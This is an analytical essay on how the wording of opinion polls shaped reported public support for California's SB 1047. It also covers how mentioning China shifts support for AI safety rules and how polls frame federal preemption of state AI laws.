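The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, covered developers who spent over $100 million training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or over $10 million adapting such a model. Before training, they would have to protect the model against theft, make sure they could shut it down, and write a safety plan. Before release, they would have to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It also required yearly outside audits and protected whistleblowers.

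The legislature passed the bill in late August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security". A narrower successor, SB 53, became law a year later.

The bill changed over the summer, which matters for judging the polls. AIPI's July poll and the Chamber's poll both took place while the version as amended on 3 July was current. That version would have created a Frontier Model Division, a new office inside an existing state agency. It would also have let the state's attorney general seek fines from developers who broke the rules, even if nobody had come to harm. Legislators later dropped the division but kept a state board, and they limited those fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

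### One bill, two descriptions

AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) polled 1,000 Californians online on 9 July. The polling firm Bold Decision interviewed 1,005 likely voters online for the Chamber on 9–12 August. Its partner Adam Rosenblatt reported the results and the wording in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024). The table compares the two questions clause by clause.

| Part of the question | AIPI, July | Chamber of Commerce, August |
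|---|---|---|
| What the bill does | Makes companies that "develop advanced AI" run safety tests | Creates a "new California state regulatory agency" to decide how companies can develop AI models |
| Penalties | Liability if a model causes "catastrophic harm" and its developer "did not take appropriate precautions" | Potentially "tens of millions of dollars in fines" for not implementing "orders from state bureaucrats" |
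| Companies affected | Developers of "advanced AI" | "Small startup companies" |
| $100 million threshold | Not stated | Not stated |
| Risks from AI | Cyberattacks and biological weapons | None |
| Supporters' case | As models become more powerful, California must make sure developers take precautions | None |
| Opponents' case | The bill will harm innovation, create "red tape" and push companies out of California, its supporters are "fear mongering", and small and open-source developers will suffer most | "Burdensome regulations" could drive companies out of the state or the country, along with investment and jobs |
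| What people had to judge | "This legislation" | "A proposal like SB 1047", "given everything you just read" |
| Support | 59% | 28% |
| Oppose | 20% | 46% |
| Neither | 22% not sure | 26% neutral |

Neither question mentioned the threshold, so respondents weren't told that hardly any small developer could afford to train a model the bill covered. AIPI's respondents were told that opponents feared for small developers, while the Chamber's were told as fact that small startups might have to pay the fines.

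The Chamber's figure for the fines is correct. The attorney general could seek up to 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones, so the maximum fines for a model with $100 million in computing costs were $10 million and $30 million. But a company that has spent that much on computing for one model is not a small startup in any ordinary sense. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an official analysis from June, had already noted that only new legislation could change the threshold. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists the range of developers covered among the points that opponents misdescribed. One provision slightly supports the Chamber: the July version also covered anyone who adapted an existing covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, with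 no minimum cost. However, few small firms would have used nearly that much computing.

The phrase "orders from state bureaucrats" matches the bill less closely. Developers would have had to consider the new division's guidance, but the fines were for violating the bill's own requirements, and the attorney general would have had to sue to collect them.

AIPI's description was closer to the bill, but it too was selective. It left out the new division and the outside audits, and it mentioned liability only for developers whose models had caused a catastrophe, when the July version allowed fines before any harm. That provision was one of the most disputed in the bill, and the AI company Anthropic was lobbying to remove it. So on this point, the 59% approved of something milder than the bill. In a second AIPI survey on 4–5 August, which asked about this directly, 69% wanted the bill to enforce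 safety standards before any harm occurred and 17% wanted liability only afterwards, according to AIPI's release, *Poll*. The omission therefore probably didn't inflate the July result much.

### The Chamber's defence

The Chamber's poll appeared in Politico's California newsletter just before the final votes in the state Assembly. The American Prospect magazine complained that the Chamber had publicised the poll without publishing the full results, then quietly added them later that day. Until then, the newsletter's readers could not check what the 46% had opposed.

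When the magazine asked about the wording, Denise Davis said on the Chamber's behalf that it came directly from the bill and that the question highlighted the part about financial penalties. This is a fair defence of the size of the fines, but not of the question's references to startups, bureaucrats or jobs leaving California. The July version of the bill does mention startups in its opening findings, but as companies whose access to AI innovation the state should protect.

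Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, called the Chamber's text a "push poll question" and said it described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill told The American Prospect that the question was "really badly biased", while AIPI had at least tried to give both sides. Strictly, a push poll is a campaign that poses as a survey to spread a message to large numbers of voters. With about 1,000 respondents, the Chamber's poll was closer to a message test, a survey that measures which arguments move people. It is quite informative as a message test, because it shows that after hearing only the case against the bill, fewer than half of voters opposed it and 28% still supported it.

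Rosenblatt's summary goes further, reporting that likely voters "express great concern" that bills such as SB 1047 could hold back innovation and hurt jobs. None of the five questions printed in the memo asked voters whether they had that concern, and the concern about jobs was in the text they had to read.

### Where the gap came from

Californians probably didn't turn against the bill between the two polls, since AIPI's second survey, which found 65% in favour and 25% against, ended only four days before the Chamber's began. The Chamber's choice to poll likely voters doesn't explain the gap either, because other polls of likely voters that year found large majorities for the bill. The samples may differ in other ways, but the questionnaires seem the most likely cause.

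The Chamber's poll began influencing respondents before they reached the bill. They first read that California was historically a global leader in technology, that many people believed AI would benefit ordinary consumers, and that experts expected up to 11 million new AI jobs in the state (population about 39 million) within five years. Asked next how important it was for the state to lead the AI industry, 80% said very or somewhat important. They then read about a bill that might drive the industry away. Nobody can separate the effect of this introduction from the effect of the question about the bill, because every respondent got both.

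Support for SB 1047 differed by 31 points between the AIPI and Chamber polls, a large gap even for a wording effect. In the HarrisX experiment on little-known topics, support was at most 8 points higher under a favourable description than under an unfavourable one. The SB 1047 gap is probably larger because HarrisX varied the comments on a topic, while AIPI and the Chamber described policies with almost nothing in common. Somebody who likes safety tests and dislikes agencies that fine startups could support the bill AIPI described and oppose the one the Chamber described without contradicting themselves.

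In its July survey, AIPI also asked about eight parts of the bill separately, and the results give some support to this explanation. Seventy-four percent supported safety measures to prevent dangerous capabilities, 73% supported an emergency shutdown, and 67% supported making companies test whether their large models could cause a catastrophe. The Frontier Model Division was the least popular of the eight, with 53% in favour, 13% against and 34% unsure. Only 36% of Republicans supported it. AIPI left this part out of its headline question, while the Chamber put a harsher version of it first and left out the popular parts.

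### Inside AIPI's July survey

Future of Life Institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024) publicised the July survey, which is available as a topline file and a file from AIPI that breaks the answers down by age, sex, party and other traits. The totals in the two files match on all 15 questions, so they come from one survey, and a count of polls on the bill should include it only once.

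The answers to different questions in that survey differ a good deal. These are the percentages for the four that asked people to take a side on the bill:

| Question | For | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you support this legislation? | 59 | 20 | 22 |
| Which side's arguments do you agree with most? | 57 | 16 | 27 |
| Should Newsom sign it? | 52 | 14 | 34 |
| Should your state representatives vote for it? | 47 | 15 | 38 |

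The first two questions included the arguments of both sides. The last two gave only the bill's name and called it "the AI regulation bill". More than a third of respondents still didn't know how their representatives should vote, even after reading the same arguments twice. Some may have liked the idea of the bill but thought a vote on it should depend on details they hadn't seen. Others may have been unable to decide without a description of the bill in the question.

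In this survey, a majority supported the bill as AIPI described it, but there was no majority for telling legislators to pass it. But supporters outnumbered opponents by about three to one on both questions, which fits Schuman and Presser's finding that this ratio usually stays about the same when the "don't know" share changes. A careful summary would be that far more Californians leaned towards the bill than against it, and many had no view.

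AIPI also asked whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, this time without a "not sure" option. Sixty percent chose "just right", 25% chose "not aggressive enough" and 14% chose "too aggressive". A campaigner could report that 85% of Californians thought the bill was just right or not aggressive enough, even though at least some of them had just said they didn't know whether they supported it. "Just right" is also an easy answer for anyone who has no idea how aggressive the bill is.

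AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, nevertheless described the results as a "decisive public mandate for AI regulation" in *New Poll*, the press release on the July survey. The release includes the 59% and the 52% but omits the 47%. It also reports 73% support for making companies test large models, but the topline results show 67%. The 73% comes from the question on emergency shutdowns, as does the 70% the release reports for tech workers. This looks like a copying mistake and doesn't change the overall picture, but readers can catch it only because AIPI published the full results.

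### The co-sponsors' polls

Organisations that had helped bring the bill forward also paid for polls, which found the highest support. In May 2024, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's co-sponsors, commissioned David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). The firm told 800 likely voters, by phone and online, that companies building the "most powerful AI systems" would have to test them for safety risks. If the tests showed a system could do catastrophic harm, such as shutting down the power grid or helping to create biological weapons, the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards". Seventy-seven percent supported the proposal, including 73% of Republicans.

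That description includes no objections to the bill, and the duties it lists sound hard to oppose. Support rose further, to 82%, after respondents heard more about the main provisions.

In September, another co-sponsor paid YouGov to ask 1,136 registered voters across the country about the bill, using almost the same description. Seventy-eight percent supported it, and 80% wanted Newsom to sign it, according to Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). Support was almost identical to the May result, even though the May poll covered only one Democratic-leaning state and four months of fierce lobbying separated the two polls. This suggests that the description mattered more than who was reading it.

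Economic Security Project Action also cites 75% support among Latino voters in California, from a poll of 902 people by the Latino Community Foundation (2024). In AIPI's July survey, 60% of Latino respondents were in favour. The AIPI figure comes from a small subgroup, so part of the gap could be due to chance.

### A question written by both sides

After critics attacked the earlier polls, Colson wrote a new questionnaire with Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. Transformer's article on the bill's successor, *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, describes Ball as a "prominent SB 1047 critic". AIPI put their questions to 1,018 likely California voters online on 13–14 September, while Newsom was deciding whether to sign the bill.

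AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* prints the first question in full. The question began with the bill's official name and said the bill set "new requirements for developers of large AI models", including safety protocols, audits and certifying compliance. It then said the bill would "create a new state board to regulate these AI models" and let the attorney general bring civil actions for violations. Next came the opponents' argument that the bill could cause "centralization of power within the AI industry" by harming open-source AI (models that anyone can download and modify), which they considered essential for competition, innovation and safety research. The question ended with the supporters' familiar warning about cyberattacks and biological weapons and their claim that California must make sure developers take precautions.

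Sixty-two percent supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Support was 68% among Democrats, 58% among independents and 53% among Republicans.

AIPI called the questions a "balanced approach" and the result a "decisive majority", but its announcement quotes neither Colson nor Ball on what the poll meant. Supporters of the bill treated the poll as conclusive. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten after the veto, calls the Chamber's poll biased and the joint one an "adversarial collaboration" that produced fair wording. The post also quotes at length from Ball's response to the veto, in which he warned AI safety campaigners against allying with groups that dislike technology in general, but conceded that this might be the easier path "given public sentiment about AI". He was not talking about the poll, but the remark suggests he didn't think the public sided with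 the industry.

The later questions in the joint poll presented the opponents' case more fully than the first. One included their arguments that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry, that laws should focus on the harms AI is already causing, and that long-term risks are a matter for the national government. Fifty-four percent agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. In AIPI's surveys in July and early August, only 16% had preferred the opponents' arguments. AIPI had written those arguments itself and included the accusation of fear mongering, which may have made the opponents sound unpleasant. Ball's help seems to have made the opponents' case a good deal more persuasive, though the joint poll's switch to likely voters could also explain some of the difference.

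Another question named well-known people and organisations on each side. The supporters included Elon Musk, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the *Los Angeles Times*. The critics included Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic House Speaker, and London Breed, then mayor of San Francisco. Support fell to 48%, with 33% siding with the critics and 19% unsure. The gap between the parties shrank from 15 points on the first question to 3, with 50% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans siding with the supporters. Many Democrats were presumably surprised to find Pelosi on one side and Musk on the other. Voters in a real campaign would have heard those names constantly, so 48% may be a better guess than 62% at how the bill would have fared.

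The joint poll also helps explain another apparent contradiction, over whether California should regulate AI at all. In July, AIPI found that 57% wanted California to lead on regulation and 16% wanted it to avoid harsh rules. The Chamber found that 51% thought AI safety policy was best handled at the federal level, and only 25% at the state level. When Colson and Ball asked what should happen if Congress did nothing, 47% wanted California to take the lead and 34% thought that only the federal government should regulate AI. All three results could be accurate, because many people apparently prefer a federal law but would accept a state law if Congress doesn't act.

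### What joint wording settles

The joint poll is evidence against the suspicion that AIPI got its majority by presenting the opposing case weakly. An opponent of the bill helped write the question, and chance could explain the differences between the result and AIPI's 59% in July and 65% in early August. The result was lower than the 70% that The American Prospect reports for a third AIPI survey in late August, but it was still a clear majority.

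The joint question also helps explain why the bill did poorly in the Chamber's poll. It mentioned a new state board and legal action by the attorney general, both of which AIPI had left out in July, and support held up. So the idea of a regulator probably didn't put off the Chamber's respondents. More likely causes are the question's mention of fines on small startups, its failure to give any reason for the bill, and the earlier question about jobs. This inference is tentative because the polls had different samples and dates. A split ballot comparing the Chamber's text with the joint text would have tested it directly.

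Ball could not speak for every opponent. His main objection in the question was about open-source AI and concentrated power, while the Chamber's was about fines and jobs. He also liked parts of the bill, and said on Lawfare's podcast after the veto that transparency about safety plans was "just a good idea". The Chamber would surely have wanted a different paragraph. There is some evidence on the Chamber's arguments, because AIPI's July question mentioned companies leaving California and harm to small developers, and respondents still favored the bill by a large margin. But no poll gave people the supporters' case alongside the Chamber's figure for the fines.

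Wording that two authors agree on isn't necessarily neutral either. The joint question opened with the bill's official name, which includes the words "Safe and Secure Innovation". The bill's backers chose those words because they sound good. Like the other questions, it also left out the $100 million threshold. Stating the threshold might have raised support by reassuring people who worried about small companies, but it might also have lowered support among those who, like Newsom, thought smaller models could be dangerous too.

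The larger limit is that most respondents had probably never heard of SB 1047, though nobody can be sure because none of the published questions asked about this. In the Chamber's poll, 87% said they had heard "a lot" or "some" about AI, but that doesn't show whether they knew about one state bill. The 38% in July who couldn't say how their representatives should vote, even after reading the arguments twice, seem not to have been following the debate. Many people will give an opinion even on a law that doesn't exist, so the share who took no side in the joint poll (13%) is a poor guide to how many had no view beforehand.

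The 62% is therefore best read as an estimate of how many likely voters would favor the bill after reading those 150 words. It is better evidence than either AIPI's or the Chamber's own wording could provide, but it doesn't show that six in ten voters wanted Newsom to sign the bill in September 2024, or that they would have noticed his veto.

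## Safety rules when China is mentioned

Opponents of SB 1047 warned that companies would leave California. The equivalent warning in national politics is that American rules would let China take the lead in AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes this fear as a powerful argument against regulation in both parties. It cites a Senate hearing in May 2025 at which Ted Cruz, a Republican, said "America has to beat China in the AI race" and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said "we want to win against China". Polls that don't mention China tend to find large majorities for safety rules. When pollsters present Chinese leadership in AI as a consequence of those rules, the majorities usually shrink, and some disappear.

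### The same voters before and after a warning

America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project associated with the former Republican House Speaker Newt Gingrich, surveyed 2,000 registered voters online on 11–14 May 2024. It asked them the same question before and after mentioning China, and published the results in late June.

In *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat*, America's New Majority Project first asked whether people preferred policies "that allow Americans to develop AI technology as quickly as possible" or policies "that put limits on its development". Sixty-six percent chose limits, 19% chose speed and 15% didn't know.

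The pollsters then told the same people that slowing down at home "could lead to China and the Chinese Communist Party becoming the world leader". They asked which was the greater risk "to the safety of the American people": rapid AI development in the United States, or China becoming the world leader in AI. This time 43% chose China, 36% chose rapid development and 22% didn't know. In a sample of that size, chance alone could explain a gap of up to about 4 points, so the 7-point difference is probably real, though 43% is well short of a majority.

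These two results are compatible, because someone can think that Chinese leadership is the greater danger and still want limits on American companies. The pollsters then repeated the first question, beginning it with "Now", to see whether the warning had changed what people wanted. The table gives the percentages for both rounds.

| Group | Limits, before | Limits, after | Speed, before | Speed, after |
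|---|---|---|---|---|
| All voters | 66 | 50 | 19 | 33 |
| Republicans | 66 | 50 | 19 | 35 |
| Democrats | 64 | 50 | 24 | 36 |
| Baby boomers and older | 73 | 52 | 14 | 30 |
| Generation Z | 55 | 53 | 34 | 35 |

The lead for limits fell from 47 points to 17. Everybody read the warning about China, and no comparison group answered the first question twice without it, so this wasn't a split-ballot experiment. Some people may have changed their answer because they took being asked again as a hint that they should. Others may have kept their first answer to seem consistent, which would hide part of the effect.

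The differences between age groups are some evidence that the warning itself caused the change. The youngest voters, Generation Z, named rapid development as the greater danger by 53% to 23%, and their policy preferences hardly changed. The oldest group named China by 49% to 31%, and its support for limits fell by 21 points. If repeating the question had caused the change, young voters' answers should have shifted too. The results by party fit this explanation less well. Democrats were slightly more worried about rapid development than about China, but their support for limits fell almost as much as Republicans' did.

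Before repeating the question, the pollsters also asked how much people trusted the Chinese Communist Party to comply with possible international agreements limiting AI, and 74% had no trust at all. Being asked this probably made American limits look even more one-sided. The 16-point drop in support for limits is therefore the effect of the whole sequence, including the trust question.

In its advice on using the data, America's New Majority Project concluded that the threat from China "can soften support for restrictions" but that "rapid development is still a minority position". This reading is fair and treats the survey as a message test. A campaigner who quoted only the 43% would leave out the question most closely related to what the government should do.

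### Caution as a defence against China

In an AIPI survey of 1,040 Americans in late June 2024, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to moving "as fast as possible to be the first country" with extremely powerful AI. In its report on the survey, TIME said that a large majority of voters were sceptical of the argument for racing ahead to compete with China.

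The two descriptions help explain why support was so high. "Careful" and "controlled" are attractive words, and AIPI said this approach would keep companies from releasing tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. A voter worried mainly about China therefore had a good reason to choose caution, while in the survey by America's New Majority Project the same worry was a reason to choose speed. AIPI also described being first as a benefit of going fast, and didn't say that the careful approach might let another country get ahead.

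AIPI's other question on the race did mention China, and the result was closer. Fifty percent wanted the United States to use its advantage in AI to prevent any country from building a powerful system, by enforcing "safety restrictions and aggressive testing requirements". Twenty-three percent wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage. Here too, respondents could choose restrictions without accepting a loss to China, since the restrictions were supposed to stop every country. It is not obvious how American testing requirements would stop a Chinese laboratory. Support for restrictions may have been lower here because respondents doubted they would work on China, because the question mentioned China at all, or because preventing all powerful AI is a far more ambitious goal than being careful.

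This kind of result doesn't seem to depend on the sponsor's politics. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters drawn at random from a national voter file. Eight in ten favoured careful development to manage the risks, and two in ten favoured rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The question again presented China as a reason for speed, rather than presenting falling behind China as a possible result of caution. The figures also leave almost no room for people who were unsure, whereas 22% didn't know which danger was greater in the survey by America's New Majority Project.

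Two years after its first poll on the race, AIPI went further in making national security a reason for control. In a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, reported in AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), one question asked whether people gave higher priority to keeping powerful AI away from "America's enemies and maintaining America's strategic advantage" or to giving developers the freedom to innovate. The first won by 71% to 17%. The question treated the two goals as alternatives, though an opponent of regulation would say that the freedom to innovate is how America maintains its advantage.

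### Losing speed and losing the lead

Other pollsters have used words such as "even if" to ask whether people would support safety rules that had a drawback. In a 2025 survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness in technology, Gallup asked whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Eighty percent said it should, Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. Only 9% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible even if that meant reducing the rules. The question didn't name anyone who might catch up in the meantime. The word "maintain" may also have raised support, because it suggests that sensible rules already exist and that somebody wants to remove them.

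The polling firm Change Research surveyed 2,299 registered voters on 23–28 March 2025. *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* reports that a smaller but still large majority, 62%, wanted strict rules to make AI "safe and fair, even if it slows innovation". Twenty percent wanted fewer rules to promote innovation and competitiveness, even if this increased the risks from AI. The question was fairer than most because it gave both options a drawback, but it didn't say that strict rules would put China ahead.

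*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters, conducted on 3–7 April 2026. A majority preferred stricter AI rules even if those rules meant potentially ceding the American lead to China. More Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, although opposition was higher among Republicans than among Democrats or independents.

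This is the best evidence that a majority can still support regulation after an explicit warning about China, but the article gives no percentages, so the majority could be 51% or 70%. Swartz, Change Research's head of product, calls the 2025 and 2026 results a "consistent pattern". But the stated downside of regulation changed from slower innovation to a lost lead, so the two surveys can't show whether opinion stayed the same. Republicans may have liked the second trade-off less. In 2025, a majority of them supported strict rules. For 2026, Swartz says only that supporters outnumbered opponents, so support could have been below half.

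A March 2026 poll used a question even closer to the one America's New Majority Project had asked about the greater danger. RMG Research, polling for Napolitan News Service (2026), asked 1,000 registered voters whether "a bigger risk" was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict regulations that "might allow countries like China" to become the world leader. Forty-three percent said limited regulation, 33% said strict regulation and 23% weren't sure. In the earlier poll, from May 2024, 43% had picked the danger from China.

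The wording probably contributed to this reversal. In 2024, people compared rapid development with "China becoming the world leader", as though it had already happened. In 2026, they compared two policies, one of which might lead to Chinese leadership. Someone who greatly fears Chinese leadership but doubts that regulation would cause it should choose China in the first poll but might choose limited regulation in the second. The 2026 question also presented companies operating with little regulation as at fault, whereas the 2024 question mentioned only rapid development.

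Opinion may have changed too. When Napolitan News Service asked the same question repeatedly, voters thought AI programs were good for America by 48% to 28% in July 2025 but were evenly divided, at 39% each, by March 2026. They had also been almost evenly divided in June 2023, so they were not obviously more negative about AI in 2026 than in 2024. Without a 2024 result for this question, nobody can say how much of the reversal came from the wording.

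### How serious the loss sounds

The table sets out how each pollster described the loss. "Rules" stands for whichever option favoured rules, limits or caution.

| Poll | What America could lose | How certain the loss is | Rival named | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Speed | Accepted as the price | None | Rules 80, speed 9 |
| Change Research, March 2025 | Some innovation | Accepted as the price | None | Rules 62, fewer rules 20 |
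| Change Research, April 2026 | Its lead in AI | Potential | China | Majority for rules |
| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | World leadership | "Might" happen | "Countries like China" | Limited regulation riskier 43, strict regulation riskier 33 |
| America's New Majority Project, May 2024 | World leadership and safety | "Could" happen, then treated as having happened | China and its Communist Party | Rapid development riskier 36, China riskier 43 |
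| Politico, September 2026 | Its place in the race | Potential | Other countries, including China | Split |

Support for safety rules is highest when the loss they cause is smallest and no rival gains from it. The kind of loss seems to matter more than its certainty, because Gallup and Change Research still found large majorities in favor in 2025 when their questions treated the loss as real. People apparently don't mind AI arriving later, but they mind more if another country gets it first, especially when the pollster names the Chinese Communist Party and asks about the safety of Americans.

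The pattern is only rough, since two of the rows compare dangers and the others compare policies, and the same voters can answer these differently. After the warning from America's New Majority Project, 43% thought China was the greater danger, but only 33% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible. So at least 10% of the voters thought China was the greater danger but didn't choose the fastest development.

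The Politico poll of September 2026 had the result least favourable to slowing down of any policy question in the table. Politico's summary, quoted by Goddard, describes Americans as "split on whether it's acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind" to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity. "Split" could mean a tie or a lead of several points. Many respondents, particularly Trump voters, prioritised staying ahead of other countries, including China.

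That result is surprising given that 63% of the same people saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Anyone certain that it would do so would presumably accept second place to prevent it, but most of them were not certain. They may also have thought that if China carried on, an American slowdown would lose the race without removing the danger.

Other results from that month suggest that the prospect of falling behind affected people's answers. People favoured a pause by a clear margin when Politico set it against the benefits of AI instead of the race with other countries. A Reuters/Ipsos poll found that more than half of Americans thought slowing AI development would be good, according to International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026). Politico put its two questions to the same sample, so a change in opinion can't explain the gap between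 the results. But the mention of rivals wasn't the only difference between the questions, since one asked what people preferred and the other asked what was acceptable.

### Reasons to include China

The best reason for a poll question to mention China is that people often want both safety rules and an American lead in AI, and these goals might conflict. In the Gallup survey, 80% wanted to keep safety rules even if that meant slower development, and 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. In Change Research's 2025 survey, 62% wanted strict rules, and 65% thought it was worthwhile to try to preserve the American lead over China. Separate questions let people favor both goals, even though a government may not be able to achieve both.

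Asking people to rate each goal doesn't solve this problem. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), from the research institute RAND, reports that 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and the same share rated their concern about China leading that high. RAND called this a "resounding yes" to the idea of a race that America must win. *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), from Pew Research Center, reports that in June 2026, 43% considered American leadership extremely or very important and another 34% considered it somewhat important. The 72% and 43% figures are closer than they look, because many of the people who answered "somewhat important" would probably have given RAND a 6 or 7.

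A ranking of priorities doesn't show what people would give up for them. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a similar ranking in a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations with an interest in AI rules. These results suggest that people care more about control than about the race, but someone who ranks control first could still reject a particular safety rule if it put China ahead.

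Voters will also hear about China whether or not a pollster mentions it. Trump has opposed slowing AI development because China might gain an advantage. A politician can't rely much on a majority that disappears as soon as someone repeats that argument. A majority that survives it, as one did in Change Research's April poll, is better evidence of public support than 80% backing for rules that seem to only cause delay.

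The AI Policy Institute's June survey also has this weakness, as only one of its questions named China in an argument against a safety proposal. Yet *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the institute's report on the survey, says that most policy questions paired each option with the strongest objection to it, and lists losing ground to China among the sceptics' main arguments.

### Reasons to leave China out

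Nobody has established that safety rules would put China ahead. The effect must depend on the rules. Requiring a company to test a model for a few weeks before release is very different from banning more powerful models for years, and "strict rules" could mean either. When a pollster says that rules could make America lose its lead, people who think this is false have to choose an answer that may not show their disagreement.

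Americans also disagree about whether the United States leads in AI. In Pew's June survey, 36% thought China was more advanced, 12% thought the United States was, 18% thought they were about equal and 33% weren't sure. So a question about "ceding" the American lead is based on a belief that only about one in eight Americans expressed. Someone who thinks China is already ahead might think regulation would do no further harm, or might think the United States must avoid any more delay.

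The warning that regulation would make America fall behind China is also a preferred argument of regulation's opponents. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American technology companies used it to resist oversight. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese companies. Under Zaller and Feldman's theory, a pollster who repeats the argument brings to mind a reason to oppose regulation. Unless the pollster also mentions a national security argument for regulation, such as that poorly protected American models are easier for China to steal, people may think only of the one against it.

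An older experiment shows that the choice of argument can matter more than the mention of China. In 2018, researchers told Americans that the United States and China were beginning an AI arms race, then gave randomly chosen groups different short articles about it. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from the Center for the Governance of AI, reports that an article urging heavy investment to stay ahead of China did little to change people's views, but one warning that the race could lead to a catastrophic war reduced support for more military spending on AI. International competition can therefore be a reason for restraint as well as speed. Because the researchers told even the people who read no article about the arms race, the experiment can't show what happens when a pollster first brings up China.

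A pollster can reduce the slant by presenting the warning as one side's claim. In its June 2026 survey, AIPI asked whether the United States should work with other countries on shared safety standards for advanced AI. It told respondents that supporters thought the risks "don't stop at national borders", and that opponents thought agreements could slow American progress "while adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions". Fifty-five percent supported shared standards and 26% opposed them, with Republicans in favour by 49% to 33%. All eight versions of federal oversight that AIPI tested in the same survey had more support, ranging from 59% to 78%. The China argument may have been the reason, but the proposal also involved working with foreign governments, which some voters dislike whatever the subject.

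Whether a question should mention China therefore depends partly on what the pollster wants to know. Other countries' behaviour is central to a treaty, a long pause or a ban on more powerful models, so a question that ignores it leaves out an obvious objection. A rule that protects whistleblowers or makes companies publish their safety plans probably has little effect on the AI race, so asking about it alongside the prospect of China taking the lead mostly measures how people feel about China.

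## Should Congress block state AI laws?

Polls on which level of government should write AI rules also include warnings about China. In early June 2025, 71% of voters in a poll for the technology industry preferred a national AI policy to separate state ones. Two weeks later, in a poll for a think tank that studies family life, 18% of voters supported a federal law blocking states from regulating AI, and 55% opposed it.

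Preemption means that a federal law blocks states from making or enforcing their own AI laws. Some polls call it a "moratorium", although it halts lawmaking, not AI. Congress can set a national standard without preempting state laws. The federal minimum wage, for example, is a floor because states may set a higher one. It would be a ceiling if Congress stopped them from doing so. Pollsters often ask whether people want a national AI policy without specifying whether it would be a floor or a ceiling.

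### Attempts at preemption since 2025

On 22 May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, with a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The provision set no federal rules to replace state ones. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) summarises the case on both sides. Supporters thought state laws would slow American companies in their competition with China, and expected national rules to follow eventually. Critics pointed to the laws at risk, such as one in Utah that stops mental health chatbots from advertising to their users. Senators later softened the provision so that states could still regulate AI but would lose federal broadband money if they did. That summer, the Senate rejected the provision 99 to 1.

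Republican leaders tried again in November, when Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, considered adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual military bill, as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). That attempt also failed. President Trump then signed an executive order telling his advisers to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework to Congress, according to *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026). ABC News reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after Trump warned them not to.

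The 2026 proposals would have replaced state laws with actual federal rules. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would block state laws on AI development for three years, but not laws on its use. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

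Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require developers of the most advanced models to manage their risks, report serious incidents and submit to independent audits. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, describes a "uniform national standard" for transparency, auditing and reporting on catastrophic risk. States would keep their powers over child safety, privacy and consumer protection. According to Capitol Releases, that change won over Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the June draft. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was still in committee in September. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new session in January.

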